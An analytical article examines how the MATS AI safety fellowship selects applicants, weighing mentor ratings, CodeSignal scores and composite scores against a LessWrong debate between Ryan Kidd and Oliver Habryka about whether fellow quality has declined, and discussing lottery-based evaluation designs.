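This is encouraging for rejected applicants, but it doesn't mean that applying twice doubles anyone's chances. People who came close the first time are presumably more likely to try again, and MATS didn't record how returning applicants had done before. Some will also have done research between applications, as Kidd advises.

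### What different streams want

Along with his general advice, Kidd warned that the best application to Neel Nanda's stream is "vastly different" from the best one to Perez and the Anthropic "megastream", which pools several mentors. Nanda relies on his long work test. For Perez's stream, Kidd stressed knowledge of safety concepts.

MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* shows how much preferences differed in Summer 2026. MATS grouped Empirical streams by subject and estimated how each skill score affected an applicant's odds of appearing on at least one ranked list, holding the other scores constant. The table shows how much those odds change when a score rises by one standard deviation, a typical difference between applicants.

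| Skill | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant research skills | ×2.2 | ×1.1 | ×1.3 |
| Machine-learning engineering | ×1.3 | ×1.4 | ×1.3 |
| Software engineering | ×1.1 | ×1.2 | ×1.6 |
| Mathematics | ×3.2 | ×0.9 | ×1.2 |
| Soft skills | ×1.2 | ×0.7 | ×1.6 |

Mathematics mattered most for interpretability, while control and oversight streams favoured software engineering and soft skills. MATS says in its commentary that control streams weighted mathematics strongly negatively, but its figure is slightly positive. Each estimate uses about 330 applicants, of whom at most 60 made a list, and MATS gives no margins of error. The large effect of mathematics is worth taking seriously, but the apparent penalty for soft skills in capability evaluations could easily be noise, so it isn't a good reason to hide management experience.

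These figures exclude Nanda's stream because it had a separate process, so they can't test Kidd's own example. Comparisons of single streams are even weaker evidence. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares 25 streams' rankings of people with those people's composite scores. The correlations run from −0.60 to 0.88, but most streams ranked ten people or fewer. Only the highest correlation, for Roger Grosse's stream, would pass the usual test of statistical significance, and chance alone would produce about one such result among 25 streams.

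Applicants can learn more from what mentors write about themselves. One mentor on the MATS site looks for undergraduates who pursue their own projects outside classes and jobs, and for experience with a project from first idea to publication. He says the most important skill is designing projects around a specific plan for impact, and he thinks almost all AI research has little or no practical value.

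## Whether the process picks the right people

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Kidd argued that the field should grow much faster and that programs like MATS could protect its quality by keeping their standards high. He added in the comments that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, was astonished. He thought it "very very obvious" that the median fellow had got worse over the last few cohorts. He said that by the end of a program, half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). Recent fellows might be better machine-learning researchers than the early ones, but he considered them worse contributors to the field.

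Habryka argued that a growing field attracts people who want its money and status, and that they learn to appear to have whatever qualities selectors reward. He thought this makes every signal of talent less reliable, so a program can't simply decide to keep its standards high.

Kidd replied that the acceptance rate had fallen sharply, and that mentor ratings, job placements and CodeSignal scores had "consistently increased", though he had no plots ready. Habryka answered that his own theory predicts a falling acceptance rate. He was right that the rate doesn't settle the question, because more applicants per place let a good process be choosier but also give a bad process more people who have learned to pass the test. Kidd told another commenter that he hadn't meant the rate as counter-evidence on its own.

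Habryka took the mentor ratings more seriously, but wanted to see them broken down by mentor. He guessed that the ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted little besides machine-learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct.

### What the two sides want from a fellow

Kidd agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about carrying out research and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy, and called this "a feature, not a bug". He disputed that half the fellows couldn't explain existential risk, and said Habryka had instead noticed a shift from theoretical to empirical research. He said the share of strong connectors, who open new research directions, had probably fallen, but he thought their number had generally grown with the program.

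Habryka accepted that people can often learn strategy on the job, but he worried about recruiting people who don't seem to care about existential risk. He also argued that large organisations will always press a training program to produce people who carry out other people's plans, even if the field has a greater shortage of people who can decide what to work on. Kidd expected mentors to value strategic knowledge more as AI takes over running experiments.

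Mentors are well placed to judge who can finish a three-month project. They may not be as good at spotting who will choose important problems five years later, and they have little reason to select for it. MATS also can't leave the whole question to mentors, because it chooses them. A commenter, Jeremy, complained that MATS had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors working on the real problems of alignment. Kidd said this referred to two people, and that the decision had been hard and was informed by a committee that included experts in their field. Jeremy praised MATS as unusually well run, but didn't accept deferring to a committee as an excuse.

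One MATS mentor in the discussion disagreed with Habryka about what to look for in technical researchers. He cared less about whether they worry about existential risk than about whether they want to understand deeply how intelligence works. By that standard, too, he found most of the projects at the latest poster session shallow. He blamed incentives, since fellows' careers benefit most from work that others can easily assess. For his own latest group, he had chosen people who would be happy to sit and think. Habryka said he could get quite excited about a program built around that goal.

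Simon Lermen was the best placed to judge, having been a fellow in cohort 4.0 in 2023 and again in Summer 2025. He guessed that quality had gone down slightly. Cohort 4.0 had more people who impressed him a lot, but also more he considered very incompetent. He called Habryka's remark about existential risk "sadly somewhat true", because some Summer 2025 fellows seemed never to have thought about the subject, but he believed most were very concerned. That makes "half" look like an exaggeration. Lermen suggested testing applicants on basic alignment questions without internet access.

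Another commenter offered a more innocent explanation for any decline in commitment: the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and once those people had taken part, later cohorts had to recruit people newer to the field.

Kidd's figures on careers are evidence against the most worrying version of Habryka's complaint. He estimated that 80% of alumni work on AI safety and that about 2% work on making AI more capable at the leading companies. The second figure leaves out similar work elsewhere, and Habryka thinks much of the safety work at those companies achieves little. Still, alumni who didn't care about the risk could presumably have found well-paid work building AI, and few alumni seem to have taken such work.

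### Did mentors' ratings rise?

Readers can check Kidd's claim about ratings against an unsigned MATS analysis from May 2026. Mentors scored fellows on skill in their research area, research execution, AI safety knowledge and alignment with MATS's mission, and MATS averaged the four scores into one out of 10.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Mean | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 6.38 to 8.12 |
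| Winter 2024-25 | 76 | 7.34 | 6.50 to 8.00 |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 6.56 to 7.75 |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 6.75 to 8.25 |

Only the first three cohorts had finished when Kidd wrote, and their average rose and then fell. That isn't a consistent increase, although he may have been thinking of older cohorts too. It also isn't the continuous decline that Habryka described.

The first three rows fit Lermen's impression that the extremes had thinned out, although they start two cohorts after 4.0. The top quarter of scores began at 8.12 in Summer 2024 and at 7.75 a year later, while the cutoff for the bottom quarter rose slightly. The differences are small, and the Summer 2024 figures don't quite agree with each other. MATS reports that 22% of that cohort scored 8 or more, which is impossible if a quarter scored at least 8.12.

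Winter 2026 has the highest average, and the share of fellows scoring 8 or more rose from 25% to 40%. In its commentary, MATS finds no clear jump in quality here, but with this many fellows the rise is probably more than chance. It may still come from how MATS calculated the scores. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives averages of 6.98 to 7.10 for the two middle cohorts, apparently because it used a different composite score. For Winter 2024-25, the choice of formula therefore changes the average by at least 0.24 points, two thirds of the later rise.

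A better formula wouldn't settle the argument with Habryka, because ratings can stay level or rise while the fellows change completely. This could happen if MATS replaced mentors who value strategy with mentors who value coding, and each group got the fellows it wanted. The breakdown he asked for would help, especially for mentors who supervised fellows in several cohorts. Separate averages for safety knowledge and mission alignment, the two ratings closest to his complaint, would also help. MATS's comparison of cohorts doesn't include the breakdown or the separate averages.

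Even those averages would need careful interpretation, because MATS found that a single underlying factor accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation in the four ratings. Mentors who are pleased with a fellow seem to rate them higher on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect.

### CodeSignal predicts admission but not ratings

Kidd also cited rising CodeSignal scores. The rise is good news only if people who do well on the test become better fellows. MATS used two statistics to examine whether they do.

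The first, AUC, measures how well a score separates two groups. For admitted and rejected applicants, it is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting ties as half. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. The second, rank correlation, compares two orderings of the same people. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

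| Cohort | Applicants (admitted) | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024-25 | 499 (60) | 0.709 | 57 | −0.106 |
| Summer 2025 | 894 (72) | 0.703 | 70 | −0.184 |
| Winter 2026 | 924 (117) | 0.783 | 71 | +0.022 |

Admitted applicants outscored rejected ones in 70 to 78% of pairs. MATS gave a zero to anyone it recorded as cheating, so part of this difference may come from rejecting cheats. Among those admitted, however, scores barely predicted how mentors would rate them. Each cohort's correlation is imprecise by itself, but combining all three gives roughly −0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.14 either way, which rules out a strong positive relationship among fellows.

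Mentors' ratings aren't enough to show that coding ability doesn't matter, because mentors rate only the people MATS admits. Applicants with poor coding scores usually needed another impressive strength to get in, so the weaker coders among the fellows are not typical of weak coders. Their other strengths can hide a real benefit of coding skill or even make it look like a disadvantage.

MATS calls its finding robust and recommends dropping CodeSignal or giving it less weight. The evidence supports giving it less weight when choosing between strong candidates. It doesn't show what would happen if MATS admitted people who can barely program, so a coding test could still be useful as a minimum standard. The evidence also doesn't cover the test MATS used for Autumn 2026, in which applicants worked with an AI assistant.

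The separate ratings are more relevant to Habryka's argument. In Winter 2024-25 and Summer 2025, fellows with higher CodeSignal scores tended to get lower ratings for AI safety knowledge (correlations of −0.18 and −0.33) and for mission alignment (−0.29 and −0.33). In Winter 2026, the correlation with knowledge was slightly positive (+0.05), and the correlation with mission alignment was weaker (−0.14).

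MATS dismisses these correlations as small and inconsistent, but the correlation with mission alignment is negative in all three cohorts, and in the first two it is probably too large to be due to chance. This suggests that MATS was admitting some people mainly for their coding and others mainly for their commitment to safety, which would explain why Habryka met fellows with little interest in existential risk while Kidd saw technical standards rising. It doesn't show that strong programmers in general care less about safety, because selecting fellows this way could produce the same pattern. It also doesn't show that the mix of fellows changed over time.

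### How much the rest of the application predicts

MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that the composite score had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting which Empirical applicants at least one stream would rank in Summer 2026. That figure is inflated because applicants with low scores usually never reached a stream, so mentors couldn't rank them. Among applicants who did reach a stream, the AUC was 0.68. This means that if you compared one applicant whom a stream ranked with one whom no stream ranked, the ranked applicant would have the higher score about two times in three.

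The score is therefore a reasonable guide to whom mentors will want, but it may not identify people who do good research. CodeSignal is a reason for caution, because it also predicted whom MATS would admit. MATS had no mentor ratings yet for fellows selected with the composite score, because the Summer 2026 cohort had only just started when MATS did its analysis.

The nearest substitute is a take-home test that Anthropic designed for its megastream. Among the 87 people who took it, results had a correlation of 0.05 with the composite and 0.15 with CodeSignal. All of them had already passed most of the selection process, which weakens any correlation, and the margin of error on the 0.05 figure runs from −0.17 to 0.26. The result therefore gives only some reason to doubt the composite.

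For earlier cohorts, MATS can compare applications with mentors' ratings. MATS says the application data explained less than 25% of the variation in ratings, which is true of Winter 2024-25 (8%) but not of Summer 2025 (34%) or Winter 2026 (26%). Explaining 26% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which would be a good result for an application form if it held up with new people.

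It probably wouldn't hold up in full, because the samples are so small. MATS used about seven measures for Summer 2025, and seven measures with no relation to the ratings would explain about 11% of the variation among 67 fellows by chance. The sample sizes are also uncertain. The analysis has 57, 67 and 55 fellows, while MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists 37, 58 and 55 for the same work.

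MATS also tried part of the new method on old applications. A simple count of the levels the language model assigned explained about 5% of the variation in mentors' ratings, compared with about 17% for the central review scores of Winter 2026. The comparison is not a fair test of the new process because the count leaves out the full scoring, and MATS warns readers not to rely on the result.

MATS concludes that an application can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that fine ranking within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". That seems right about the form and the tests, but it may be too pessimistic about the whole process, because these figures leave out what mentors learn from interviews and work tests. MATS also concludes that the applicant pool probably limits quality more than the scoring method does. This goes beyond the evidence, because ratings that stayed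 level across four cohorts could equally mean that mentors adjust their expectations to the fellows they get.

### Choosing fellows by lottery

If ranking the best applicants is largely guesswork, choosing among them by lottery would do little harm. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter with a background in global health suggested that MATS hold such a lottery for one intake, then follow both those who got in and those who didn't. The two groups would be alike at the start, so later differences in their careers would show what the program had achieved. Surveys of alumni can't show this, because people good enough to get into MATS might have done well anyway.

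Kidd first took this as a proposal to test how MATS selects people. He replied that AI may be only a few years from human level, so every cohort counts, and that slightly worse fellows could waste the best mentors' time. He also described mentors as MATS's main client. They are volunteers who want only the strongest people, and MATS can't make them supervise someone they didn't choose. He added that the most important results, such as new organisations and leading jobs, usually take another 6 to 18 months to appear.

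After the commenter explained that the trial would measure the program's effect, Kidd said it might show how fellowships compare with academic grants or public campaigns, help donors compare AI safety with other causes, and help MATS staff find more useful work. The commenter doubted the first benefit, since the alternatives would need equally careful studies, but thought a trial could show MATS which parts of its program to change.

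Kidd has a deeper objection to measuring impact. MATS aims to reduce existential risk, which nobody can observe directly in the near term, and he thinks substitutes such as jobs and publications "might be highly misleading". A program could place many people in research that turns out to be useless or harmful. This problem is serious, but it applies equally to the mentor ratings and placements he cited against Habryka. A trial would at least show whether MATS causes the placements it reports.

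Kidd also argued the other side. He said MATS might be doing harm by choosing fellows badly when it could improve quickly and cheaply. He added that a panel of experts might give an early indication of impact by judging fellows' research at the end of the program.

His point about mentors is the strongest practical objection, but it doesn't rule out a smaller lottery. Another commenter suggested choosing at random only among applicants so close that their ranking is mostly noise. Mentors could name several people they'd be equally happy to supervise, and MATS could choose among them by lottery.

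The main weakness of a small trial is that it can reliably detect only large effects. Suppose MATS had drawn lots for 63 places among 126 applicants near the cutoff, and 80% of those who got in later worked in AI safety. The trial could reliably detect an effect only if fewer than about 58% of the others did. It would probably miss a smaller benefit, which could still be worth having.

An evaluation specialist in the same discussion preferred to compare past applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. This wouldn't require a lottery or force mentors to take anyone. The two groups would differ slightly from the start, and several programs would probably have to pool their data. But much of the information on careers is already public.

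Neither design fully tests selection, because that requires knowing how low-scoring applicants perform once admitted. MATS could start with a small group from Summer 2026. Streams ranked five of the 14 applicants who reached them because of their CodeSignal scores, and about 13 of the 118 (excluding Nanda's trainees) whom MATS added because they were recommended for particular streams. Mentors' ratings of those who became fellows would give a first indication of whether the composite score is turning away people who would have done well.
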